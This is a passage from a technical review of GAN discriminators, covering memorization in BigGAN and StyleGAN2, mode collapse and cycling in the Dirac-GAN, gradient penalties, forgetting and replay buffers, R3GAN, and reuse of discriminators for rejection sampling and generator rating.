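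Bai and colleagues also trained ordinary small networks to generate points on a circle and on a spiral. At several stages of training, they trained a separate discriminator from scratch to measure the gap between real and generated points. This gap rose and fell with the true Wasserstein distance. They conjecture that GANs lose variety in practice because training fails to find good weights, rather than because finite discriminators are too weak.

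Arjovsky and Bottou's results support this. Their new discriminators easily told the images made by frozen generators from real ones, so those generators hadn't come near the stalemate in the theorem. A new discriminator could in principle succeed by memorizing its real examples. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* describes how to rule this out by training the new discriminator on one part of a held-out set and measuring its accuracy on the other part.

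Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, answer the theorem more directly, arguing that it helps if a discriminator cannot tell a distribution from a finite sample of it. The generator is meant to learn the target, but training supplies only n examples. A discriminator that could perfectly tell the target from those examples would push the generator to reproduce them. A weaker discriminator scores the examples and the target almost the same, so at first it pushes the generator towards both.

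They proved this in a simplified model that has no generator network and adjusts the generated density directly. After training for a time t on n examples, the error is at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks like 1/√t as the density approaches the target, and the other grows like t/√n as the density starts to fit random quirks of the sample. The terms balance when t is about n^(1/3), and stopping there leaves an error of about n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many examples. In 100 dimensions, a generator that merely repeats its training examples would need roughly 10^30 times as many to halve its error.

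If training continues forever in this model, the density always eventually reproduces the training examples. Yang and E therefore attribute success to weak discrimination combined with early stopping. Their best stopping time depends on how far the initial density is from the unknown target, so a developer couldn't calculate it in advance. In practice, developers watch sample quality and keep the best version.

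### Testing a discriminator on new photographs

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, tested whether large discriminators memorize their training data. While training BigGAN on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million labelled training photographs, they noticed that the discriminator's loss approached zero. They then ran discriminators on the training photographs and on ImageNet's validation photographs, which were not used in training. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training photographs correctly, but only 50–55% of the validation photographs. The result was similar for every regularization method they tried.

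Brock and colleagues compared the generator's pictures with the nearest training photographs and found them visibly different, so the generator had apparently not memorized anything. A generator trained against a discriminator that had memorized its examples could therefore still make new pictures, and these were the best anyone had produced from ImageNet at the time. They conclude that a discriminator's role is to distil the training data into a useful signal for the generator, and that this role doesn't explicitly require it to generalize. Shrinking the discriminator or randomly disabling some of its units made training worse, although both changes should reduce memorization.

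The training and validation sets consist entirely of real photographs, so accuracy is the share that the discriminator classified as real. On the validation set this was about half, which Brock and colleagues describe as "no better than random guessing". Some readers of the paper were puzzled, because the discriminator should have scored near 0% if it had learned to accept only its training photographs, and near 100% if it had learned what photographs look like in general.

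One explanation for the 50% result is that training never directly constrained the scores of new photographs, so they fall on either side of the threshold more or less arbitrarily. An ideal discriminator's scores are likewise arbitrary for inputs that occur in neither distribution, and with a finite training set, nearly every new photograph is effectively such an input. One response was only that the discriminator doesn't generalize, since 50% is what a coin flip gives. That doesn't explain the result, because a discriminator's score is a fixed function of the picture and could have been negative for nearly all new photographs.

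Another suggestion was that the memorization is only approximate. The discriminator has far fewer weights than the training set has bytes, so it can't store every photograph. It might instead rely on features common among the training photographs, or accept any image close enough to one of them, and half of the new photographs might pass such a test. This is possible, but the comparison with bytes is weak support for it, because recognising a photograph takes much less information than reproducing it. BigGAN's discriminator for 128 by 128 pictures has 88 million weights, or about 69 per training photograph, which could be plenty for recognition.

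The validation accuracy alone doesn't show that the discriminator learned nothing general about photographs, because its scores for generated pictures also matter. Every update uses newly generated pictures, so a loss near zero means that the discriminator was rejecting most generated pictures it had never seen before. If it accepted half of the new photographs and hardly any of the new generated pictures, it would classify about three-quarters of an equal mixture correctly, which is much worse than its performance on training photographs but clearly better than guessing.

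The figure may also depend on when it is measured. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained the GAN StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of 70,000 photographs and tracked the discriminator's scores throughout training. The scores of training photographs and generated pictures overlapped at first and then drifted apart, while the scores of held-out photographs moved closer to those of generated pictures. The generated pictures began to deteriorate at about the time the overlap disappeared, which happened earlier with smaller training sets.

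Perhaps BigGAN's 50–55% was measured partway through the same drift and would have kept falling towards 0% if training had remained stable. I find this more convincing than the idea that 50% is special. But BigGAN and StyleGAN2 differ in architecture, loss and data, so only repeated held-out tests during a BigGAN run could settle the question.

### What data augmentation changed

Karras and colleagues turned their observation into a measure of overfitting:

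$$r_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D_{train}] - \mathbb{E}[D_{validation}]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{train}] - \mathbb{E}[D_{generated}]}$$

Each term is the discriminator's average raw score on one kind of picture. r_v is 0 if held-out photographs score as high as training photographs, and 1 if they score as low as generated pictures. Since holding photographs back shrinks an already small training set, the developers mainly used another measure, r_t, the share of training photographs with positive scores minus the share with negative scores. They aimed for an r_t of 0.6, at which about 80% of training photographs score as real. For BigGAN's discriminator, 98% accuracy would correspond to an r_t of 0.96.

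Their remedy was to randomly distort both real and generated pictures before the discriminator receives them. The program applies each distortion, such as a flip, rotation, shift or colour change, with probability p. Every few batches it raises p if r_t is too high and lowers it if r_t is too low. The discriminator rarely receives the same version of a training photograph twice, which makes individual photographs harder to memorize.

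The generator gains nothing by producing rotated or discoloured pictures as long as the distorted real and generated pictures can match only when the originals match. If the program turned every picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability, upright and upside-down faces would become indistinguishable, and the generator could produce faces in any orientation. If the program leaves some pictures alone, upright faces remain the most common, and the generator has to reproduce that. In the experiments, the distortions were unlikely to leak into the generated pictures while p stayed below about 0.8.

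With this method, training no longer deteriorated on any of the face subsets, and the discriminator's scores for real and generated pictures continued to overlap. Its gradients also remained detailed. Without augmentation they became simplistic, because the discriminator relied on a few features and left the generator free to produce nonsense elsewhere in the picture. On a set of 1,336 faces from artworks, augmentation cut the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures, from 57 to 18. Shrinking the discriminator didn't prevent overfitting and generally made results worse, as it had with BigGAN.

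Augmentation helped less as the training set grew. With 140,000 faces (the full collection plus mirror images), every kind of augmentation made the results worse. When Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on 292 million photographs, training remained stable for hundreds of thousands of updates, but on ImageNet it usually collapsed without heavy regularization. At their batch size, 200,000 updates go through ImageNet about 320 times, while even 500,000 would go through the larger collection only three or four times. The discriminator therefore had much less opportunity to memorize the larger collection, though stable training is only indirect evidence that it didn't.

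Other researchers tried to limit overfitting without distorting the images. *Deceive D* (2021) mixes some generated images into the real batch, labelled as real, to make the discriminator less confident. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, penalise steep changes in the discriminator's score. They argue that discriminators trained with the original GAN loss generalise poorly and that this prevents the generator from learning the target distribution.

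BigGAN fits that argument poorly, because its discriminator misclassified half of the new photographs while its generator set records. A related penalty stabilised BigGAN's training, but at the recommended strength it reduced the inception score, a measure of how recognisable and varied the pictures are, by 45%. Brock and colleagues got better results by letting the discriminator overfit and using a generator saved before training collapsed. This resembles the early stopping that Yang and E recommend, except that by then BigGAN's discriminator had memorised its training photographs, while its generator had not.

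## How the discriminator changes during training: mode collapse, cycling and forgetting

BigGAN's generator had to be saved before training collapsed, and many GAN runs fail much earlier. Often the generator makes one kind of picture for a while, switches to another, and later returns to the first. A discriminator that had learned the target distribution, or had kept what it learned about earlier fakes, ought to prevent that return, so these failures are evidence about what discriminators retain. But training two networks against each other can also fail for reasons unrelated to memory, and much of the evidence fits both explanations.

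### The cycle behind mode collapse

Suppose half of the real photographs show cats and half show dogs, and the generator has collapsed to making only cats. The ideal scores are then 1/3 for cats and 1 for dogs, as in the earlier example with two equally common groups. Training could continue like this:

1. The generator shifts its samples towards dogs, because they score higher.
2. The discriminator now receives generated dogs, and the score for dogs falls to 1/3.
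3. The batches no longer contain generated cats, so every cat in them is real and the score for cats climbs back to 1.
4. The generator shifts its samples back towards cats.

In step 3 the discriminator loses what it had learned about the generator's cats. An ideal discriminator would do the same, so this forgetting isn't a defect of the network. The ideal score depends only on the target distribution and the current generator.

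If the generator once made fakes that resemble no real photograph, such as five-legged cats, and then stopped, neither the real nor the generated batches contain any. The objective then requires the discriminator neither to raise their score nor to keep it low, so whether it still rejects them depends on how later updates happen to change its weights.

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* why the generator tends to collapse. The discriminator is fixed during each generator update, and the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to always output the sample the discriminator scores highest. Each update is therefore a small step towards producing only that sample. They compare the two networks' repeated adjustments to rock-paper-scissors, where players who keep responding to each other's last move can cycle forever.

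They demonstrated this cycling on points in a plane. The real points formed eight tight clusters, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2, with neighbouring clusters more than 70 standard deviations apart. An ordinary GAN's generator put nearly all its points on one cluster at a time and moved around the circle from cluster to cluster for as long as training continued.

Their remedy, unrolling, makes the generator's update account for the discriminator's response. Before each generator update, the program simulates several further discriminator updates against the current generator. It scores the generated samples with the simulated discriminator and traces the gradient back through the simulated updates as well. The generator's gradient therefore reflects that piling samples onto one cluster would soon lower that cluster's score. The program then discards the simulation and gives the real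 discriminator one ordinary update. With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

Unrolling also helped on images. Metz and colleagues put a handwritten digit in each of a picture's three colour channels, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many a small generator produced. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, the count rose from 31 without unrolling to 327 with ten simulated updates. When it was half the generator's size, the count rose from 628 to 817. Larger networks avoided this kind of collapse without unrolling and produced all 1,000 combinations.

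Lost variety is hard to notice by eye. On CIFAR-10, pictures from generators trained with and without unrolling looked equally good. Metz and colleagues then searched for the noise vectors that made each generator's output most closely match particular training images. Among four settings of the method, the one with ten simulated updates gave the best match for 61% of the images, and ordinary training for less than 1%.

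Two further tests on the ring help distinguish a failure of memory from a failure of optimization. In one, Metz and colleagues kept the simulated discriminator updates but didn't trace the gradient back through them. Training became stable with the same number of simulated updates as before. On this simple task, scoring the samples with a discriminator that had been updated against the current generator was enough. That discriminator had no extra information about earlier generators, so the original cycling looks like a failure of optimization.

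In the other test, Metz and colleagues trained the generator against five discriminators saved at different times. Training became less stable the older the saved discriminators were, although they should have been harder to fool as a group if they had retained useful knowledge of the target. Metz and colleagues suggest that a discriminator's estimates are accurate only in the regions where it was trained, so the generator can move to regions where a saved discriminator is wrong and can no longer correct itself. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the result counts against the idea that a discriminator saved from a failing run contains a general standard of realism.

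### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to a GAN with only two parameters, θ and ψ. Every real example is the number 0, and every generated example is the number θ. The discriminator gives an input x the score ψx. They called this the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. The solution is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generated examples match the real ones and the discriminator scores every input 0.

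With the Wasserstein loss, the discriminator tries to raise the real score minus the generated score, which is −ψθ, and the generator tries to raise its own score, ψθ. If both update at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the new values are

$$\theta' = \theta + 0.1\,\psi, \qquad \psi' = \psi - 0.1\,\theta$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$\theta'^2 + \psi'^2 = 1.01\,(\theta^2 + \psi^2)$$

The squared distance from the solution therefore grows by 1% at every step, wherever training starts. The left half of the table shows a run that starts with the sample at 1 and a flat discriminator.

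| Step | Sample θ | Slope ψ | Sample θ with penalty | Slope ψ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 47 | −0.04 | 1.26 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The sample reaches the data at about step 16, but the slope is then near its steepest, so the discriminator pushes the sample past the data. The slope starts to flatten only after that, and it has reversed by step 32. The sample moves back, overshoots again, and after 63 steps is further from the data than it was at the start.

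The discriminator's slope in this game is minus one tenth of the sum of all the sample's past positions. At step 16 the sample is almost exactly at the data, but the slope still reflects the fifteen steps the sample spent to the right of it. This slope, the discriminator's only number, is a running total of past errors, so it describes neither the target nor the current generator.

With the original GAN loss, growth near the solution is slower, about 0.25% per step at the same step size, but it doesn't stop. A smaller step size doesn't solve the problem either. Mescheder and colleagues proved that even with infinitely small steps, the two numbers circle the solution at a constant distance. When the networks took turns updating, as they usually do in practice, the numbers cycled without approaching the solution. Even starting the generator exactly on the data doesn't help if the discriminator's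 slope isn't zero, because the objective doesn't push the slope toward zero until the sample has moved away.

A gradient penalty supplies that reason. It charges the discriminator for steep scores, here by subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from its objective, where γ sets the strength. With γ = 2 the discriminator's update becomes

$$\psi' = 0.8\,\psi - 0.1\,\theta$$

In the right half of the table, the sample approaches 0 without overshooting, and the slope shrinks as it gets there. The factor 0.8 makes each past error count for less with every step, so in this tiny game the penalty stabilises training by making the discriminator forget faster.

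For real networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions of the penalty. R1 penalises the squared gradient of the score at real examples, and R2 does so at generated ones:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}\left[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\right]$$

Here D(x) is the raw score before it is converted to a probability. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with either penalty, training converges if it starts close enough to the solution. The proof assumes that some setting of the generator reproduces the target exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it. It doesn't show that training from an ordinary starting point gets close to the solution.

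The Dirac-GAN's flaw also appears whenever the real data lie on a thin surface within the space of possible data, as real images probably do. The discriminator's output can then slope away from the surface without worsening its objective, and this slope pushes generated samples off the surface. Earlier work had proved local convergence without a penalty, but only for distributions that fill the space around them. When Mescheder and colleagues trained GANs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on large celebrity portraits, training quickly collapsed without a penalty but stayed stable with R1.

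Adding noise to the examples also makes the Dirac-GAN converge. The Wasserstein GAN doesn't converge if the critic gets a fixed number of updates per round, because the critic's ideal slope jumps from one extreme to the other as the generated sample passes 0. Training with the popular Wasserstein penalty, which pushes slopes towards 1, doesn't converge either, because a discriminator with a slope of 1 at the solution keeps moving a generator that is already right.

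### Measuring what discriminators forget

In the Dirac-GAN, a linear discriminator can never give points on both sides of the data lower scores than the data itself. A larger network could score the data high and everything around it low, and then its scores would not have to reverse. *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) examined whether real discriminators do this. Catastrophic forgetting is a network's loss of an old skill when it trains on a new task. Here, each version of the generator is a new task for the discriminator.

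They first trained a small GAN on a ring of eight clusters and mapped the discriminator's scores over the whole plane. Scores rose in almost every direction away from the current fakes, whether or not there were real points in that direction. The scores changed once the fakes moved, and the discriminator at update 3,500 classified fakes from update 3,000 as real. The generator circled the ring indefinitely, much as in the experiments of Metz and colleagues.

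To test a discriminator trained on handwritten digits, Thanh-Tung and Tran took real images and gradually added or subtracted a fixed random pattern. A discriminator that had learned what digits look like should give its highest score to the unaltered image. After 100,000 updates, the score for every image they plotted fell steadily as they moved from subtracting the pattern to adding it. After 200,000 updates, the score rose instead. They reported the same behaviour in all ten runs. The discriminator's scores for a fixed set of old generated digits also fluctuated erratically between updates 10,000 and 200,000.

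This result is the clearest support for "only the current generator's errors", because the real digits stayed the same while the discriminator's scores around them reversed direction. But it comes from simple fully connected networks trained with the most basic optimizer. A convolutional GAN trained on faces forgot less, and its discriminator's score had a local peak at many real faces. With the same design on CIFAR-10, the discriminator couldn't tell real pictures from noisy ones, and its scores again reversed direction.

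Gradient penalties changed the result on digits. With R1, or with a penalty on the discriminator's slope between real and generated examples, real images stayed at local peaks of the discriminator's output throughout training. With the second penalty, the discriminator also kept scoring old fakes below 0.5. Thanh-Tung and Tran argue that a peak at a real example separates it from fakes on every side, so the discriminator can use what it has learned against each new generator without having to overwrite it.

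I read this as the best evidence in these experiments that a discriminator can learn something lasting about real data, though the knowledge is quite local. Under R1, some heavily distorted digits scored higher than the real ones because the penalty doesn't apply so far from the data. The peaks are also at training images, and BigGAN's discriminator showed that accepting training images doesn't guarantee accepting new ones. With a weaker penalty, the peaks became so narrow that generated samples a short distance away received almost no gradient. The generator then lost variety even though the discriminator hadn't forgotten anything, so mode collapse doesn't prove forgetting.

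Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, measured forgetting more directly. They trained a GAN on handwritten digits and saved a set of 70,000 generated images at regular intervals. They then trained one new discriminator to completion on each set in order, always against the same real digits. After each new set, it became much worse at recognising the previous set as fake. But as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, a discriminator in ordinary GAN training gets only a few updates before the generator changes, so their test probably exaggerates how abruptly it forgets.

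They reduced the loss with elastic weight consolidation, a method that estimates which weights mattered for earlier fakes and penalises changes to them. On the ring of eight clusters, it raised the average inception score from 2.8 to 7.7, close to the score of about 7.9 that real points would get. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. The Fréchet inception distance fell by 16% for a plain convolutional GAN, but by only 6% for one with a normalised discriminator and 2% for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. These small gains suggest that forgetting was not the main remaining problem in the two better designs.

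Liang and colleagues also had to allow some forgetting. Early discriminators are poor, and protecting their weights permanently could preserve their mistakes, so the method weakens the protection over time.

### Showing the discriminator old samples

A simpler remedy is to save old fakes and keep training the discriminator on them. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) did this in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*. Their generator made computer-rendered pictures of eyes look more realistic, to help train a second network to estimate where a person is looking. Half of the fakes in each discriminator batch came from the current generator and half from a replay buffer of earlier fakes. After each update, new fakes replaced a random part of the buffer.

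The gaze estimator's average error on real photographs was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it, when the generator added obvious artefacts around the corners of the eyes. Training the estimator on the unimproved renderings gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so adversarial training without the buffer had made the pictures slightly less useful as training data.

Replay changes what an ideal discriminator computes. If half of the fakes come from the current generator and half from a buffer with distribution p_old, the derivation for the ordinary case gives

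$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_g(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_{old}(x)}$$

Suppose the generator now matches the target perfectly, while the buffer contains only old five-legged cats. Real photographs and current samples score 2/3, and five-legged cats score 0. Without the buffer, photographs would score 1/2 and the score for five-legged cats would be undefined. Replay therefore gives the discriminator a lasting record of the generator's mistakes, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the discriminator, including in language-model training. The scores still don't reveal the target distribution, because common and rare photographs get the same score. The record also omits any kind of fake that this generator never made.

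Thanh-Tung and Tran showed why old samples can stop the cycling. They gave the Dirac-GAN a discriminator with a hidden layer, which can form a peak. The discriminator still learned a score that rose steadily in one direction when it was trained against only the current fake, and they proved that no discriminator trained this way can do better. When they added one old fake from the other side of the data, the discriminator formed a peak at 0 and the sample settled close to it. One old fake is enough in one dimension, but Thanh-Tung and Tran warn that the number of stored samples needed to cover an image distribution would grow exponentially with the dimension.

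Old samples made training more stable, whereas the old discriminators that Metz and colleagues saved made it less stable. An old sample's label remains correct because the sample is still fake whatever the generator does later, but an old discriminator's scores were fitted to an earlier version of the generator.

Other methods reduce forgetting without old samples. Momentum, which most optimizers use to carry part of each update into the next, made the discriminator's map of the ring much steadier. Thanh-Tung and Tran also weighted real examples ten times as heavily as fakes, which discourages the discriminator from giving low scores to real examples far from the current fakes. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average inception score over ten runs from 2.1 to 3.4, a larger gain than their gradient penalty produced.

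### Failures that have nothing to do with memory

It is doubtful that training needs a discriminator that keeps information from earlier rounds. Li, Madry and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, studied a target made of two equal bell curves on a line. The generator already had the right shape and only needed to find the two centres. The discriminator accepted any number that fell inside either of two intervals. They proved that if the discriminator finds its best intervals from scratch before every generator update, keeping nothing from the previous round, the generator reaches the target from practically any starting point.

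The experiments compared the best-response discriminator with one that adjusted its intervals by ordinary gradient steps, using a grid of starting centres and 120 random starting discriminators for each. The best-response discriminator succeeded every time unless the two generated curves started in exactly the same place, in which case they can never separate. Training with gradient steps often ended in collapse or at the wrong centres, and unrolling by five steps reduced the number of failures but did not eliminate them.

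One cause was what Li and colleagues call discriminator collapse. An interval helps the discriminator if it contains more real than generated probability. If generated numbers are more common than real ones throughout the interval, shrinking it slightly always improves the discriminator, so the gradient shrinks it to nothing. A better position may exist elsewhere on the line, but the interval can't reach it by small steps that each improve the discriminator. Once the interval has zero width, it cannot widen again and no longer influences the generator. Giving the discriminator more updates against the same generator only completes the collapse.

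So a discriminator can fail to learn even the current generator's errors. The cause is poor optimization, since the best intervals were available but gradient steps didn't find them. The proof covers one small family of distributions, which overlap everywhere. When the distributions of real and generated images barely overlap, a best-response discriminator under the original loss would leave the generator without a gradient, so training the discriminator to completion doesn't solve the problem in general.

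In other cases the game may have no stable solution, or Nash equilibrium, in which neither network can do better by changing its strategy alone. Suppose real examples are split equally between two points and the generator can output only one point at a time. Whichever point it picks, the best discriminator scores the other one higher, so the generator gains by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that GAN games can lack even a local equilibrium, in which neither network could gain from a small change to its own strategy. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof of a single solution doesn't conflict with this, because it assumed networks of unlimited capacity.

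Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a different standard, the proximal equilibrium, which accounts for the generator moving first and the discriminator responding. Roughly, the generator faces a discriminator that may improve its response but is penalized for moving far from its current position. They proved that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN satisfies this standard. Cycling in a game without a Nash equilibrium is little evidence of forgetting, since two players with perfect recall could also have no reason to stop.

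### How much better design can fix

Developers have since removed much of the instability by changing the loss. In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) traced mode collapse to the way the original loss scores real and generated examples separately. If one threshold divides all the real examples from all the fakes, the generator can lower its loss by moving every sample just past that threshold, even if they all land in the same place. They proved that the original loss has exponentially many collapsed states where training can get stuck, while the relativistic pairing loss, which compares each generated example with a real one, has none.

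Training can still cycle when the loss has no traps. In the Dirac-GAN, the real example always scores 0, so subtracting its score changes nothing and the generated sample cycles as before. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, therefore combined the paired loss with both R1 and R2. They proved that paired training without a penalty doesn't always converge, and that adding either penalty makes it converge when it starts near the solution.

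They tested the combinations on the 1,000 stacked digits, using a small network without the usual stabilising tricks:

| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced | Divergence from equal proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Original | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.93 |
| Paired | R1 only | Training failed | – |
| Original | R1 only | Training failed | – |

Using both penalties together made training stable, and pairing then restored the missing variety. R1 alone failed at every strength tested, although in theory it is sufficient near the solution. Early in training, the generator is far from the solution, and R1's penalty on real examples does little to control the discriminator's scores for fakes. In the failed runs, the gradients at generated samples exploded.

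With a stable loss, Huang and colleagues could remove StyleGAN2's accumulated tricks and use a more modern network, which they called R3GAN. It reached a Fréchet inception distance of 2.75 on photographs of faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It also produced all 1,000 digit combinations, with a divergence of 0.03, while StyleGAN2 produced 940. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, its recall, which measures how much of the real variety the generator covers, was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for an earlier BigGAN model and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested larger ImageNet pictures or text-to-image generation. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) later adopted the method for time-lapse images of embryos, where training data are scarce.

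R3GAN shows that developers can prevent mode collapse and cycling by choosing a better loss and network design. It has no replay buffer, yet its training is stable and its generator covers nearly as much variety as a diffusion model. Its gradient penalties may work partly by reducing forgetting, as Thanh-Tung and Tran found on digits, so its success doesn't show that forgetting is harmless.

R3GAN's results don't show that its discriminator has learned the target distribution. Huang and colleagues measured the generator's output and didn't test whether the final discriminator still rejects early fakes. At the solution their proof describes, the discriminator gives all real examples the same score, and the gradient penalties flatten its slope around them. Mescheder and colleagues observed this in two dimensions, where the discriminator's raw score was zero everywhere near the data after training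 with R1 or R2.

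## What trained discriminators can be reused for

In practice, training doesn't reach the point where a discriminator gives every realistic input the same score, which would make it useless for any other task. A trained discriminator may therefore still contain useful information. Researchers have tested this by reusing discriminators for other tasks, some much closer to the original than others.

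### Filtering the generator's own samples

The closest job is correcting the generator that the discriminator trained against. In theory the pair determines the target distribution, so a user could correct the generator's output by discarding some of its samples. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, keep each sample with probability

$$a(x) = e^{\,d(x) - d_{max}}$$

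where d(x) is the discriminator's logit and d_max is the highest logit of any generated sample. For the earlier generator that made only dogs and cats, the density ratio is 0.75 for cats and 0.67 for dogs, so the procedure keeps every cat and 89% of the dogs, which restores the right balance between the two.

The procedure needed several changes to work with real images. Nobody can compute d_max exactly, so Azadi and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 samples. A single sample with an extreme logit then makes the acceptance probability of all the others tiny. In one test, 98.9% of 20,000 generated pictures had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance. They therefore shifted the scores until roughly the best fifth of each batch had a better than even chance of acceptance. Their ImageNet discriminator was also trained with a loss that doesn't make its output a probability, so they added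 a new final layer and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures.

With these changes, the inception score of the paper's best ImageNet model improved by 22%, from 62.4 to 76.1. Its Fréchet inception distance, which is more sensitive to missing variety, improved by only 8%, from 14.8 to 13.6. So the discriminator seems to have been better at removing bad pictures than at restoring the right proportions.

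An experiment on 25 equally common clusters of points shows that raw discriminator scores can be misleading. When Azadi and colleagues kept only the samples that the original discriminator scored above a fixed threshold, those samples came from just 4 of the 25 clusters. Training the discriminator further against the frozen generator raised this to 20. The full method, which combined further training with random acceptance, kept nearly all of the clusters and raised the share of points close to a cluster from 70% to 90%. Because the points in all 25 clusters were equally real, a high score from the original discriminator did not measure realism, even for samples from the generator it was trained against.

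Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, avoided the need for d_max. Their method holds one current image and repeatedly draws a new one from the generator. It replaces the current image with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{r(x_{new})}{r(x_{current})}\right), \qquad r(x) = \frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}$$

A new image with a higher density ratio always replaces the current one, and a new image with half the current image's ratio replaces it half the time. Each output typically took 640 such steps. With a perfect discriminator and enough steps, the outputs follow the target distribution, except that they omit anything the generator never makes.

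The ratio is only right if the discriminator is calibrated, which means that 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 are real, and likewise for other scores. Turner and colleagues tested this on held-out images with the statistic

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i \left(y_i - D(x_i)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_i D(x_i)\left(1-D(x_i)\right)}}$$

where y is 1 for a real image and 0 for a generated one. Suppose a discriminator gives 0.6 to each of 1,000 images, half of them real. The numerator is 500 − 600 = −100, the denominator is about 15.5, and Z is about −6.5. A calibrated discriminator would almost always stay between −3 and 3.

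Over 60 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, the Z of a DCGAN's discriminator ranged from −77.6 to 49.0. Z is negative when the scores are too high on average and positive when they are too low, so the discriminator overestimated the share of real images at one stage and underestimated it at another. The held-out photographs came from the same collection throughout, which makes these swings hard to reconcile with the idea that the score settles into a stable standard of realism.

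Turner and colleagues corrected the discriminator's scores by setting aside a tenth of the training data and using it to fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. The calibration statistic Z then stayed between −2.9 and 3.6. Such a curve never reverses the order of two images, so the discriminator's original ranking was more reliable than its raw scores were as probabilities.

Che and colleagues didn't discard samples at all. They adjusted the noise vector that goes into the generator, by up to 1,000 small steps that raise the discriminator's logit while keeping the vector plausible, with a little randomness at each step. A flawed picture can then turn into a better one. The three methods can be compared on the same DCGAN design, by inception score:

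| Method | CIFAR-10, raw scores | CIFAR-10, recalibrated | Faces, raw scores | Faces, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.88 | – | 2.33 | – |
| Rejection sampling | 2.98 | 3.07 | 2.51 | 2.87 |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 3.11 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 3.11 |
| Adjusting the noise vector | 3.68 | – | 3.37 | – |

On a stronger GAN, Che and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 score from 8.22 to 9.05, and recalibration added only 0.04. Without recalibration, the Fréchet inception distance fell from 21.7 to 15.8. This discriminator may have been better calibrated to begin with, but they didn't report testing this.

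These gains mean that the discriminator had detected errors that the generator never learned to avoid. Azadi and colleagues suggest that producing a distribution may be harder for a network than detecting another network's errors in producing it. Even BigGAN's discriminator, which accepted only about half of new photographs, could help improve the generator's output. *Metropolis-Hastings view on variational inference and adversarial training* (2018) describes resetting the discriminator's last layer, retraining it to estimate the density ratio, and improving the output of every GAN tested, including a BigGAN saved just before its training collapsed.

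Later researchers developed many variants, which *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) criticizes mainly for how much computation they require. Outside GANs, *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) uses a discriminator to filter samples in approximate Bayesian inference. It reports that five to ten epochs of discriminator training per round are enough, even without full convergence.

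In all of this work, the discriminator only has to be accurate on real data and on samples from its own generator, as Turner and colleagues point out. The work therefore supports the modest claim that a discriminator learns its own generator's errors in usable detail, but it does not show how the discriminator would score other inputs.

### Scoring other generators

*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) used tournaments to test discriminators on generators they had not faced in training. In each match, one discriminator classifies a batch of real images and a batch from one generator, and every mistake counts as a win for the generator. A chess-style rating system converts the results into a skill rating for each discriminator and generator, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

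The first tournament used 20 saved versions of the generator and 20 of the discriminator, all from one DCGAN run on photographs of house numbers. When every generator played every discriminator, the generators' average win rate rose through training, along with a standard measure of image quality. When Olsson and colleagues left out matches between versions from distant stages, the win rate stopped being informative. Later generators then faced only the stronger discriminators from nearby stages, so their win rates didn't necessarily rise as they improved. The skill ratings still tracked the improvement because they compare early and late versions indirectly, through matches with the versions in between.

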